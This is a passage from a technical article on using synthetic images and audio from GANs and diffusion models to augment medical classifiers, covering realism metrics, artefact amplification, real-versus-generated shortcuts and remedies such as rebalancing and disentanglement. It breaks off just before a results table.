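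The researchers also repeated the experiment with fewer real images, down to a sixteenth of the original set, or about 925. Generated images still brought no advantage on dermatoscope images, so having few real images does not by itself make a generator useful.

Vu and colleagues tested much smaller datasets. They formed 18 subsets of 18 to 500 patients from six collections of MRI and CT scans, and used 60% of each subset for training. One StyleGAN2 produced scans together with outlines of the organs or tumours. In another approach, one network drew the outlines and a second filled in the scan. They added 20 to 500 generated patients to the training data and trained a segmentation network with and without ordinary transformations.

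In 16 of the 18 subsets, none of the 26 training methods differed significantly from any other. In the other two, the models trained without generated scans were among the best, and some of the models trained with 400 or 500 generated patients were significantly worse. A subset of 20 patients left only about four for testing, and comparing 26 methods on so few patients can miss substantial differences. The null results on the larger subsets are more convincing.

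The evidence for sound is thinner. To detect COVID-19, McShannon and colleagues used 4,963 cough recordings from Coswara, a public collection that volunteers recorded themselves. They trained each generator only on coughs from infected people and added 558 generated coughs to that class. F1 here is the unweighted average over the two classes.

| Training data | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Real coughs only | 0.645 | 0.745 |
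| With VAE coughs | 0.646 | 0.748 |
| With GAN coughs | 0.609 | 0.726 |
| With diffusion coughs | 0.644 | 0.746 |
| Average of all four models | 0.664 | 0.761 |

McShannon and colleagues trained each model once. The "±" value after each augmented F1 is only the difference from the baseline, not a measure of variation between runs. The test set had about 167 infected coughs, which gives an AUC of 0.745 a standard error of roughly 0.02, so even the GAN's apparent harm could be chance. Averaging several models usually improves results whatever data they were trained on, so the last row would need to be compared with an average of four models trained on real coughs alone.

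Another weakness is that the researchers split the recordings at random and do not say whether they kept each participant's coughs together. They also say they added 558 generated coughs to 1,116 real ones, but 1,116 is the number of infected coughs in the whole dataset, and the training set should have contained only about 781. If the generators learned from all 1,116, they learned from the test coughs too, which would favour the augmented models. Those models still showed no clear gain. The coughs may also have contained little sign of COVID-19. Coppock and colleagues' audio classifier lost most of its apparent ability to detect the disease once they matched people on symptoms.

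### Why realism scores are not enough

Before training a classifier on generated images, most researchers check how realistic they look. In the JMIR AI review, 101 of the 160 studies used an automated measure and 50 used human readers. The most popular measure in this literature is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through a network trained on everyday photographs, which describes each image by 2,048 numbers, and then compares the two sets of numbers:

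FID = ‖*μ* − *μ*_g‖² + tr(*Σ* + *Σ*_g − 2(*ΣΣ*_g)^½)

Here *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of the real images, *μ*_g and *Σ*_g are those of the generated ones, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. Lower values are better.

A low FID does not guarantee that generated images will be useful for training. A generator that copied the training set exactly would score a perfect 0 and add no information. Swapping the labels "ill" and "healthy" on all the generated images would not change the score. FID also uses only means and covariances, so it can miss differences in the shape of a distribution. For example, a feature that is −1 in mild cases and +1 in severe ones, in equal numbers, has the same mean and variance as a bell curve centred on 0. A generator whose output followed that bell curve would score perfectly on this feature, even though it produced mostly in-between cases that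 do not exist.

Small datasets make FID even less reliable. A covariance matrix of 2,048 features estimated from 181 images can describe at most 180 independent directions of variation. Bissoto and colleagues add that a network trained on everyday photographs may not respond to the details that matter in medicine. In their experiments, StyleGAN2 had the best FID (16.0), but GANs that filled in an outline of the lesion (16.6 and 19.3) tended to give better classifiers. The comparison is not quite fair, because those GANs could make only one image per outline and so added fewer images.

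Other researchers have found the same mismatch. The *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (2024), from a competition in medical image generation, cites work in which FID did not always track measures relevant to the medical task and images that looked right had the wrong spatial statistics. In cell microscopy, Lesmes-Leon and colleagues reviewed 46 studies and found no agreement on measures, baselines or datasets.

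OC Academy's *Synthetic radiomics data validation flaws* describes a study that García-Hidalgo and colleagues published in June 2026. They used 50 public datasets of radiomics data, which are tables of measurements taken from medical images. Quality scores for the generated data did not predict whether it would improve a model under simulated external validation. Scores and gains correlated when the researchers pooled different generators, but not within any single generator. A developer who has already chosen a generator therefore can't use the score to tell whether its output will help on a particular dataset.

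Expert ratings can miss a different problem, a lack of variety in the generated images. In Haberl and colleagues' study, four physicians sorted real from generated bone scans with an average accuracy of about 48%, roughly chance, which shows that individual scans look plausible. But a reader who judges one scan at a time cannot see that a generator keeps producing the same few patients or never produces a rare form of the disease. The generated heart-tissue patches described at the start also passed as real to two pathologists, yet they barely changed the classifier's score. Expert ratings also take a lot of work. For *Brain tumor segmentation using synthetic MR images*, one neuroradiologist spent about 12 hours on 600 sets of images.

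### ScoreCard, a broader check

In *Beyond Fidelity* (November 2026), Kahaki, Webber and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration describe ScoreCard, a free toolkit for checking generated images. The paper starts from the observation that an image can score well on realism and still contain impossible anatomy. ScoreCard extracts the same features from real and generated images, such as texture, the shape of cell nuclei or the output of a pretrained network. It then reports six properties separately instead of combining them into one number.

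| Property | What it asks | How ScoreCard measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Congruence | Do the features have similar distributions in real and generated images? | Distances between the distributions |
| Coverage | Do the generated images span the same range? | Variance, and the volume of the region the samples enclose |
| Constraint | Do they obey anatomical and geometric rules? | Share of images that break a rule |
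| Completeness | Are all the necessary data fields present? | Share of missing fields |
| Consistency | Is completeness similar across patient groups? | Differences between groups |
| Comprehension | Does the documentation explain how someone made the data? | Qualitative criteria |

For *N* images and a set of rules *k*, the constraint violation rate is

CVR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ max_k *I*(*s*ᵢ, *c*_k)

where *I* is 1 if image *s*ᵢ breaks rule *c*_k and 0 otherwise. An image that breaks three rules counts once. Coverage has to accompany this rate, because a generator that repeated one flawless scan would break no rules at all.

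ScoreCard can define a violation as a feature outside the range found in real images, but that range is unreliable when there are few patients. With 20 real patients, the chance that a 21st falls outside their range on any one feature is 2/21, or about 10%. With ten independent features, 63% of new real patients would break at least one rule. A developer with a small dataset should take the limits from anatomy textbooks or a larger reference collection.

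Kahaki and colleagues tried ScoreCard on tissue slides, mammograms and CT scans of the head, and found biases, a lack of variety and gaps in coverage. They did not test whether better scores lead to better classifiers. A developer can use ScoreCard to justify rejecting a set of generated images, but not to show that the images will improve a model.

Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes a second method from the same month. It reports that statisticians from Virginia Tech and three other universities combined statistics with computational topology, which describes data by features such as connected pieces and holes. They compared generated mammograms with real ones to see whether a trial of an imaging device would reach the same conclusion with either. Generated images for such a trial should match real patients as closely as possible, but augmentation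 would gain nothing from a perfect match to the patients already in the training set.

### When generating is worth trying

The studies differ most clearly in what their generators learned from.

| Study | Generator learned from | Classifier's real training data | Effect of generated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haberl and colleagues, metastases | 9,170 patients at another hospital | 181 patients | AUC +0.33 |
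| Ktena and colleagues, slides | Labelled images and 1.8 million unlabelled ones | Up to 455,954 images | Accuracy +7.7 points at a new hospital, with colour changes |
| Ktena and colleagues, X-rays | 201,055 images | The same images | AUC +5.2% on another collection |
| Bissoto and colleagues | Up to 14,805 images | The same images | Gain on one of five test sets |
| Vu and colleagues | 60% of 18 to 500 patients | The same patients | No significant gain |
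| McShannon and colleagues | At most 1,116 coughs | About 3,470 coughs | No clear gain |

The largest improvement came from external augmentation, in which the generator was trained on data from many patients the classifier had never seen. The X-ray result shows that synthetic images can help without outside data, but that generator was trained on a very large dataset, and the gain appeared under a distribution shift. None of the studies in the table found a reliable gain when the generator was trained on the same small dataset as the classifier.

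Room for improvement also matters. The metastasis classifier had plenty, because it was barely better than guessing at a task that other hospitals' data showed was feasible. The cough classifier's score of 0.745 may already be close to the best achievable from coughs.

In the running example, a voice generator trained on 80 of the 100 speakers would learn about the disease from about 40 patients. Pretraining it on thousands of other voices would add variety in accent, age and pitch, but not in the disease unless some of those speakers had it and were labelled as having it. Recordings of 500 patients from another clinic would be a much better source of variety in the disease.

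Before training a generator, a developer can estimate the possible gain by training the classifier on different numbers of real speakers. Generated speakers from the same population are at best as informative as new real ones. Suppose the AUC, averaged over many random selections of speakers, is 0.74 with 40 speakers and 0.76 with 80. That doubling adds about 0.02, and later doublings usually add less. Going from 80 speakers to 800 takes about 3.3 doublings, so even a perfect generator that supplied 720 new speakers would probably add less than 0.07. A generator trained on only those 80 speakers would add even less.

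## Keep generated samples from carrying artefacts

A generative model learns the artefacts in its training data along with the signs of disease. In the running example, 90% of patients used the clinic microphone, so a generator may give 90% of its synthetic patients the clinic sound, or strengthen the pattern and give it to nearly all of them. It may also add an artefact of its own, because generated samples usually have small peculiarities that real ones lack. If one class contains more generated samples than the other, those peculiarities predict the label.

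### Frames, rulers and hair on generated skin lesions

Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, counted artefacts in real and generated images. They trained StyleGAN2 on 30,118 skin images, both as a single conditional GAN that took the diagnosis as an input and as two separate GANs, one for benign lesions and one for malignant ones. A trained annotator then looked for hair, rulers, dark frames and other marks in 1,000 benign and 1,000 malignant images from each source. The table gives the counts, with benign images first.

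| Source | Frame | Ruler | Short hair | No artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 57 / 251 | 211 / 287 | 45 / 51 | 269 / 141 |
| Conditional GAN | 84 / 365 | 186 / 110 | 8 / 8 | 352 / 328 |
| Separate GANs | 78 / 381 | 94 / 41 | 4 / 16 | 412 / 289 |

Frames became more common in both classes, and the correlation between frame and malignancy rose from 0.27 in the real images to 0.34 and 0.36 in the generated ones. The counts understate the change because every frame on a generated benign lesion was faint or only a few pixels wide, while the malignant lesions had large black frames or strong vignettes. Thick black frames therefore appeared only on malignant lesions in the generated images.

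Among the rarer artefacts, short hair almost disappeared from the generated images, and the GANs never produced dust, paper or printed dates. Mikołajczyk and colleagues conclude that GANs amplify strong biases and reduce weak ones. The ruler counts don't quite fit this description, because rulers were more common on malignant lesions in the real images but on benign lesions in the generated ones. A difference of 186 to 110 is too large to be chance, so a developer can't assume that a weak association will fade.

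### Did the classifiers rely on the artefacts more?

The researchers trained classifiers on different mixtures and counted how many predictions changed when they pasted each of 25 artefacts onto 7,530 real test images. For the augmented training sets, they added 15,000 malignant images and no benign ones, which was the best of several mixtures they had tried.

| Training data | F1 (%) | Changed by a frame | Changed by a ruler | Changed by dense hair |
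|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92.0 | 129 | 81 | 109 |
| Real + conditional GAN | 89.7 | 223 | 79 | 439 |
| Real + separate GANs | 91.5 | 59 | 81 | 122 |
| Conditional GAN only | 80.4 | 290 | 200 | 325 |
| Separate GANs only | 76.0 | 413 | 154 | 1,089 |

Classifiers trained only on generated images were the most sensitive to almost every artefact. Adding images from the conditional GAN to the real ones made the classifier more sensitive to frames and much more sensitive to dense hair. Adding images from the separate GANs seemed to halve its sensitivity to frames, even though those images had the strongest association between frames and cancer.

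That last result is weak evidence of a benefit. The counts are averages over only five frames, and for the classifier trained on real images the standard deviation was 119, almost as large as the average. The medians, 77 and 51, are much closer together than the averages. The study also did not test a less reassuring explanation. All the generated images were malignant, so the classifier could have recognised them by traces of the GAN and relied less on the frames.

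### Diffusion models: guidance can strengthen a link

Diffusion models can have the same problem, and how much depends partly on the settings used to draw samples. Most developers use guidance, which pushes each sample towards whatever distinguishes the requested class from the rest of the data. In idealised form, guidance of strength *w* changes the distribution of samples *x* for class *y* to

*p_w*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *y*) · [*p*(*x* | *y*) / *p*(*x*)]^*w*

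An artefact that is more common in one class counts as a distinguishing feature of that class. In the running example, 90% of patients but 50% of all speakers used the clinic microphone. With *w* = 1, the clinic microphone gets a weight of 0.9 × (0.9/0.5) = 1.62 and the phone gets 0.1 × (0.1/0.5) = 0.02, so the share of generated patients who sound as if they were recorded on the clinic microphone rises from 90% to 98.8%.

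Real samplers follow this formula only approximately, but Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) observed changes in the direction it predicts in *How I Met Your Bias*. They trained diffusion models on handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit, and on faces in which age correlated with sex. Stronger guidance strengthened the association in the generated images. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, the same trained model produced a weaker association than its training data had.

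The number of steps mattered even without retraining or a change of guidance. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, for portraits of a lawyer, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. Adding steps soon stopped improving image quality but kept raising the share of men. The network's size can matter too. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) found that a base model roughly reproduced the proportions of two digits in its training data, while deeper models exaggerated them. None of these experiments used medical images, so the size of the effect on scans or voices is unknown.

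In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) tested whether a diffusion model reproduces a rare artefact from medical training images. They added a distinctive mark, such as a grey circle, to a single training image, trained the model, and generated 50,000 images. They then used two classifiers to look for the mark and for the original image around it. The marked image appeared 57 times when the training set had 546 breast ultrasound images, and twice when it had 4,708 chest X-rays. It never appeared with training sets of about 12,000 or more images of other kinds.

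The models either failed to reproduce the mark or copied the whole image containing it. They did not transfer it to new patients. A generator trained on a few dozen patients is therefore likely to repeat an artefact from one recording by copying that recording. A generator trained on thousands may lose the artefact, but may lose a rare sign of disease in the same way.

Dombrowski and Kainz also found that unusual requests make copying more likely. This is a problem when balancing a dataset, because balancing requires requesting the rarest combinations. In the running example, a request for "patient, phone" could return near copies of the five patients who used phones.

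### When "generated" becomes the shortcut

Suppose a dataset has 900 healthy and 100 sick patients, and a developer adds 800 generated sick patients to balance the classes. A model that labels every generated sample "sick" and every real sample "healthy" is right for 800 + 900 = 1,700 of the 1,800 training samples, or 94%. In a clinic, where all the patients are real, it would label every sick patient "healthy".

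A large network would probably also learn to recognise some of the 100 real sick patients. But if it can distinguish real samples from generated ones, it can learn to classify the two groups separately, and the real group still has only one sick patient in ten. The 800 generated samples then do little to balance the classes.

Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Simplicity*, showed the extreme case on heart ultrasound. They trained a network to distinguish two standard views, one showing two of the heart's chambers and the other all four. They used 400 training images of each view and varied the proportion that came from a diffusion model. They then tested the network on 100 real and 100 generated images of each view.

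When all the two-chamber training images were real and all the four-chamber ones were generated, the network did well on test images that followed the same pattern. Its accuracy was nearly zero on real four-chamber images and generated two-chamber images, because it had learned to distinguish real images from generated ones instead of distinguishing the two heart views. When about half of the training images of each view were generated, accuracy was consistent across all four combinations of view and image source.

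The researchers found the same pattern with handwritten digits, but accuracy declined more gradually as the mixture became less balanced. They suggest that ultrasound views are harder to tell apart, so the model relies more on the easy cue. The amount of data could also explain the difference. The digit experiment used 6,000 images per class, so with a 95% match between source and label, 300 images per class broke the pattern, compared with only 20 in the ultrasound experiment.

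Some of the difference between real and generated samples may come from how the files are saved. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026), a study of generated chest X-rays, notes that detectors of fake photographs often rely on compression and resolution. If the real X-rays are compressed and the generated ones are not, a classifier can use that difference too. Passing every image through the same resizing and compression removes this clue, but not the traces the generator leaves in the image itself.

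Adding generated samples to only one class doesn't always cause visible harm. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports that extra generated melanomas raised the AUC from 0.925 to 0.945. In the study by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, roughly four-fifths of the malignant training images and none of the benign ones were generated, yet F1 fell by only half a point. Their training set still had about 4,000 real malignant images, which was enough for the classifier to learn what real cancers look like, but a study with 40 real patients lacks that safeguard.

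### Rebalancing leaves a loophole

Giving each class an equal share of generated samples prevents the simplest version of this shortcut, but it is not always enough when a developer uses generated samples to counter an existing artefact. In the running example, the developer could add 40 generated phone recordings of patients and 40 generated clinic-microphone recordings of controls.

| | Clinic microphone | Phone |
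|---|---|---|
| Patients | 45 real | 5 real, 40 generated |
| Controls | 5 real, 40 generated | 45 real |

The microphone now has no correlation with the diagnosis, and 40 of the 90 speakers in each class are generated. But a model can still use the microphone if it can distinguish generated speakers from real ones. The clinic microphone usually indicates a patient among real speakers, but always indicates a control among generated ones. A model that learns both patterns correctly classifies 90 of the 100 real speakers and all 80 generated ones, or 170 of 180 (94%). It would still classify new real speakers by their microphone, as it could before the generated speakers were added.

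Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that adding generated samples cannot remove this problem entirely as long as real and generated samples differ. This is because the real samples stay unchanged, and the artefact still predicts the label among them.

Their remedy is to train the network in two stages, first on generated images alone, with equal numbers of every combination of label and artefact, and then on the real images. Because the two kinds of image are never mixed during training, learning to tell them apart doesn't help the network. They tested this on photographs of animals whose backgrounds usually matched the species, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of animal and background.

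| Training | Accuracy, worst group (%) |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 |
| Real images, rebalanced with generated ones | 59.5 |
| Balanced generated images first, then real ones | 72.6 |

Ordinary rebalancing nearly doubled the worst group's accuracy, so it can still help despite the loophole. However, the second stage can bring the original shortcut back because the real data have not changed, and Qraitem and colleagues recommend combining it with other corrections. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, had also been trained on a vast number of outside photographs, including many of animals in unusual places, an advantage few medical developers have. A voice generator trained on the 100 speakers would have examples of only five patients on phones.

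### Sex and fluid around the lungs

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested rebalancing on the detection of pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from CheXpert. They selected the training images so that sex predicted the diagnosis. At a link of 0.95, for example, 95% of the women had an effusion and 95% of the men did not. At 0.5, sex did not predict the diagnosis.

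They trained generators on these biased images and generated one image for every real one, with the link reversed. They then trained a classifier on both sets and tested it on real images without the artificial link. They split the data by patient and averaged the results over three random seeds.

Some of the generated images were entirely new, and others were counterfactual images, which are real X-rays edited to show how the same person might look with, say, the effusion removed. For each kind, the researchers tried three ways of setting the patient's other attributes. The table shows the best AUC of the three, in per cent, when all the training images had labels.

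| Link between sex and effusion | No augmentation | New images, best | Counterfactual images, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (none) | 91.4 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| 0.8 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 0.9 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| 0.95 | 81.8 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| 1 (complete) | 50.3 | 51.8 | 52.7 |

The classifier scored 9.6 points lower with a 0.95 link between sex and diagnosis than with no link, and the best method recovered 2.5 of those points. It may not have recovered more partly because the researchers balanced sex and diagnosis only across the combined data. In that data, 95% of real men were healthy, compared with 5% of generated men, so a classifier that could recognise generated images could still use sex to predict diagnosis in both groups. The study did not test whether the classifier did this.

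When effusion was completely linked to sex, nothing helped much. The training data included no women without an effusion and no men with one, so the generator could not learn which features came from the disease and which from the patient's sex.

The paper's table doesn't fully support its conclusion that augmentation improved the classifier at every link strength and with every amount of labelled data. At least seven of the 126 results fall below the baseline, five of them with full labels. At a link strength of 0.9, one method lowered the AUC from 85.1 to 83.5, and the average of all six methods was slightly below the baseline. Most of these drops, and several of the gains, are small enough to be due to chance.

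Augmentation helped more when few images had labels. With labels for 1% of the data and no link between sex and effusion, the AUC rose from 78.3 to 87.2. This was one of the largest gains in the study, and it can't have come from removing a shortcut, because the data had none. The generator could also learn from the unlabelled images, which probably explains much of the improvement. With the same label rate and a link of 0.95, the best gain was 3.4 points.

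### Changing the disease without changing the patient's age

The three ways of setting the other attributes give different results when the developer changes one attribute. In these data, older people have more effusions, and both age and fluid reduce lung volume. Suppose a developer wants a healthy version of an X-ray from a 75-year-old with an effusion.

| Method | Age | Lung volume |
|---|---|---|
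| Deterministic | Stays at 75 | Stays reduced, as if the fluid were still there |
| Undirected | Redrawn to suit a person without effusion, so probably younger | Redrawn to match |
| Causal | Stays at 75 | Recalculated for a 75-year-old without effusion |

The causal method uses a diagram of which variables affect which others. Removing an effusion lets the lungs expand but doesn't change the patient's age. The undirected method uses only the association between age and effusion, so it adjusts either one to fit the other. When Ibrahim and colleagues changed the effusion and estimated the patient's age from the new image, the estimate was off by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected method and less than four years with the other two methods.

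The undirected method strengthened the link between age and disease. It fixed the diagnosis before drawing an age, and the generated patients fell into a younger healthy group and an older ill one. Drawing ages this way would have reproduced the original link if the generator had learned it exactly, but the researchers report that the generator exaggerated it. In the real data, patients with an effusion were on average only 4.4 years older than those without one. The deterministic and causal methods did not let the diagnosis influence age, so their samples weakened the link.

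The effect on classifiers was modest. The researchers tested them on MIMIC, a chest X-ray collection from another hospital, and compared AUC across age groups. Without augmentation, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.087. Adding generated images reduced it to 0.070 with the undirected method, 0.055 with the deterministic one and 0.052 with the causal one. The undirected method therefore narrowed the gap about half as much as the causal one. Overall AUC would not have revealed this difference, because it was almost the same for both methods.

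The causal method works only if the diagram is right. In an experiment with coloured digits, the researchers reversed the diagram's arrows, and the method did as badly as the worse of the other two methods in each test. A developer who doesn't know the causes may be better off keeping the other attributes fixed.

An edit can still change the wrong feature. *DeCoDEx* (2024) used diffusion models to edit chest X-rays in which a black dot or a medical device was correlated with the diagnosis. The standard method mostly altered the dot or device and left the disease largely unchanged, so an edited image labelled "healthy" may still show the disease. Using an artefact detector to guide the edits directed the changes to the disease instead.

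In the running example, a generator would make the equivalent mistake if it turned a patient's recording into a "healthy" one by making it sound as if it was recorded on a phone. The developer should keep the original microphone sound or choose the microphone by coin toss, then use a microphone classifier to check that the generated recording has the intended sound.

### Training generators on generated samples

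The distortions accumulate if a developer trains a new generator on an earlier one's output. Rare findings can also disappear by chance, even if the earlier generator is perfect. If a finding occurs in 1% of patients and the generator produces 100 synthetic patients, the probability that none has the finding is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, a second generator trained only on those 100 has no examples from which to learn the finding.

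He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, measured the combined effect on chest X-rays. They trained a generator on real images, then trained each new generation only on images from the one before. The FID rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 115.9 in the fourth. Pneumonia and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, became much rarer, while common findings such as an enlarged heart stayed fairly stable. The share of men rose from 53% to about 70%.

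Generating more images did not help. When He et al. increased the number in each generation, to five times as many by the fourth, the share of men reached 74%. Mixing in real images worked better. With 75% real images, the distortion in patients' ages was about a quarter smaller, but with 25% it was no smaller. He et al. suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data should be real.

Few developers would deliberately run four such rounds, but it could happen by accident if someone trains a generator on a dataset that a colleague has already augmented, or on a public collection that contains generated images not labelled as such.

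### Rules for adding generated samples

1. Audit the real data before training the generator, and record the artefact for every sample. For skin images, much of this work exists already. Stoecker and Stanley (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, provide masks that mark hair, ink, rulers and dark edges in a large public collection.
2. Give the generator the artefact as a separate input, and choose its value independently of the diagnosis. If some combination of artefact and diagnosis never occurs in the real data, recruit people who have it, because the generator cannot learn it.
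3. Count the artefacts in a few hundred generated samples of each class, and note how strong they are as well as how often they occur. Repeat the count after any change to the guidance or the number of steps.
4. Don't use a realism score as a filter for artefacts, since a realistic copy of a framed lesion includes the frame. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, found that the generator settings with the best FID also produced the images closest to the training photographs.
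5. Keep the share of generated samples equal in every class. With 900 healthy and 100 sick patients, adding 800 generated sick ones would require 7,200 generated healthy ones to match. It is easier to add one generated sample per real one, 900 healthy and 100 sick, and deal with the remaining imbalance by choosing a suitable threshold.
6. If the purpose is to break up an artefact, equal shares per class leave the loophole open. Train on balanced generated samples first and on real ones afterwards, and compare the result with ordinary mixing.
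7. Save real and generated samples in the same format, with the same processing. Then train a classifier to tell them apart within each class. If it succeeds, rules 5 and 6 matter all the more.
8. Limit the number of generated samples when real ones are scarce. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) found that 40,000 generated image slices, balanced across demographic groups, improved a classifier trained on 40,000 or more real slices. The same 40,000 made it worse when there were only 500 real ones.
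9. Mark every generated file as generated, keep the real data separately, and train any later generator on the real data.

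## Compare augmentation with other remedies for shortcuts

When an audit finds a shortcut, a developer can use augmentation to vary the artefact, for example by pasting rulers onto images of both classes or generating the missing combinations of artefact and diagnosis. Other remedies reweight existing samples, change the training objective or change which patients are included. These remedies require different knowledge of the artefact, and most work poorly when few patients are exceptions to the link between the artefact and the diagnosis.

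| Remedy | What the developer must know | How it fails with few patients |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or mask the artefact | Where it is, or how it changes the signal | There are too few people to tell whether a trace remains |
| Reweight or resample groups | Which samples have it | A few exceptions dominate training, or the network memorises them |
| Train the model to ignore it | Which samples have it | The penalty also discourages accurate diagnosis, and its strength is hard to tune |
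| Learn from a teacher trained on cleaner data | Which samples are free of it | The teacher overfits, or passes on the shortcut from a few contaminated samples |
| Start from a pretrained model | Nothing | Fine-tuning can still teach the model the shortcut |
| Recruit people who break the link | Which combinations are rare | Suitable patients may be hard to find |

### Removing and reweighting

Removal is the most direct remedy, but it is often incomplete. Cleaning the Pitt recordings removed most of the cue from the silences, while similar cleaning left some of it in ADReSSo. Masking can also create a new artefact. If most rulers in skin photographs are on malignant images, patches covering them will mark malignant images just as the rulers did. Masking similar areas in every image avoids this, but may hide part of a lesion.

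Reweighting leaves the samples unchanged and multiplies each one's loss by a weight *w*ᵢ, so that training minimises Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ. In the running example, giving each of the ten exceptional speakers a weight of 9 makes all four combinations of diagnosis and microphone count equally. Resampling, which repeats their recordings instead, has a similar effect. Both can fail if a large network memorises every speaker, because the loss on the exceptions is then almost zero and multiplying it by nine changes little. Stopping training early or using stronger regularisation can help.

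### Training a model to ignore a named cue

A developer can instead change the training objective so that the model's internal features carry no information about the artefact. In adversarial training, one classifier predicts the diagnosis *y* from those features and a second predicts the artefact *c*. The part of the network that computes the features is trained to minimise

*L_y* − *λL_c*

where *L_y* and *L_c* are the two classifiers' losses and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The second classifier tries to reduce its own loss, while the features change to increase it.

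Other methods split the features into one part for the diagnosis, *z*₁, and another for the artefact, *z*₂. They add a penalty *λD*(*z*₁, *z*₂), where *D* measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. This approach is called feature disentanglement, though the term often includes adversarial training too.

Both approaches have a problem when the artefact and the diagnosis are correlated. In the running example, a perfect diagnosis would also identify the microphone for 90 of the 100 speakers. A model whose predictions were completely independent of the microphone would have to label the same share of people as ill in both microphone groups, although 90% are ill in one and 10% in the other. It could classify at most 60% of the speakers correctly, even if it could detect the disease perfectly. Balancing the groups first removes this conflict.

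### Rebalancing compared with disentanglement

Müller and Berens (2026) tested these remedies separately and together in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In their first dataset, of handwritten digits, line thickness was linked to whether the digit was below five. In the second, of chest X-rays from CheXpert, patient sex was linked to pleural effusion. In the third, of retinal scans, they linked drusen (deposits that can indicate eye disease) to an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of fine detail.

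In each training set, the label and the artefact matched in 95% of samples. The researchers compared rebalancing, which repeats samples of the rare combinations, with adversarial training and three dependence measures: distance correlation, mutual information estimated by another network (MINE), and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The table shows the AUC, in per cent, on medical test images in which the link between label and artefact was reversed.

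| Method | X-rays, alone | X-rays, with rebalancing | Retina, alone | Retina, with rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 84 | 74 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 64 | 72 | 93 | 92 |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 85 | 88 | 98 |
| MINE | 85 | 84 | 97 | 97 |
| MMD | 49 | 77 | 82 | 93 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation. The retina results support this, but on the X-rays the combination was only one point better than rebalancing alone, and the standard deviation across training runs was four to five points. The conflict between removing the artefact and predicting the diagnosis may explain why distance correlation did so poorly on the X-rays without rebalancing. It can't be the whole explanation, since MINE did well without rebalancing. MINE took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with two minutes for rebalancing alone and three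 for the recommended combination.

After rebalancing, a simple classifier could predict sex from the features used for diagnosis with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% after adding distance correlation and 50% by guessing. The similar AUCs suggest that this remaining information about sex did little harm to the diagnosis.

The remedies helped less when the link was weaker. They brought no substantial gain on the digits until the match exceeded 85%, or on the retina scans until it reached about 90%, though several methods already helped on X-rays at 70% to 85%. The running example has a 90% match, so it is near the point where the gains began on the digits and retina scans.

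These experiments drew on about 100,000 X-rays and 60,000 retina scans, so even 5% of the training images probably came from many patients. Ten exceptional speakers give any of these methods much less information.

Several shortcuts make the shortage worse. Diagnosis and one yes-or-no artefact form four groups, but adding two more artefacts makes 16, some of which may be empty in a small study. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) extended the mutual-information method to several named shortcuts in *MIMM-X*. When they reversed two links at once, the extended method's accuracy was 82.8% on brain scans and 70.4% on chest X-rays, compared with 81.9% and 70.3% for rebalancing. On brain scans without any link, rebalancing did better, at 87.3% compared with 82.6%. These results give little reason to abandon rebalancing for the more complex method when every group contains enough people.

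Augmentation can sometimes provide the information that such penalties need. When software pastes part of one image into another, it can record where every pixel came from. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, used this information to penalise a model's sensitivity to pixels outside the object it should recognise. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 80.7% on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, but by less than one percentage point on two other collections. The method might reduce a model's reliance on a ruler beside a skin lesion, but it can't separate a microphone's sound from the voice, because both occupy the same parts of the recording.

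### A teacher trained on cleaner data

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) uses a small set of images without the artefact to guide training on a larger set with it. The method is a form of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match a "teacher" network's predictions.

They first trained the teacher on 20% of the images, all free of the artefact, and then kept it fixed. Small classifiers attached to intermediate layers of both networks predicted the diagnosis at several depths. The student trained on the remaining images, minimising

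*L* = *L*_CE + Σᵢ KL(*p*ᵢ ‖ *q*ᵢ)

where *L*_CE is the ordinary classification loss, *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the student's and teacher's predicted probabilities at layer *i*, and KL measures how much they differ. If the student becomes confident because of the artefact, its predictions move away from the teacher's and the loss rises.

The researchers used 2,914 chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung and 1,120 photographs to detect malignant skin lesions. They added either faint noise across the image or a small square in a fixed or random position. The table shows AUCs for models trained on data in which the mark always matched the diagnosis, then tested on unmarked images from other collections.

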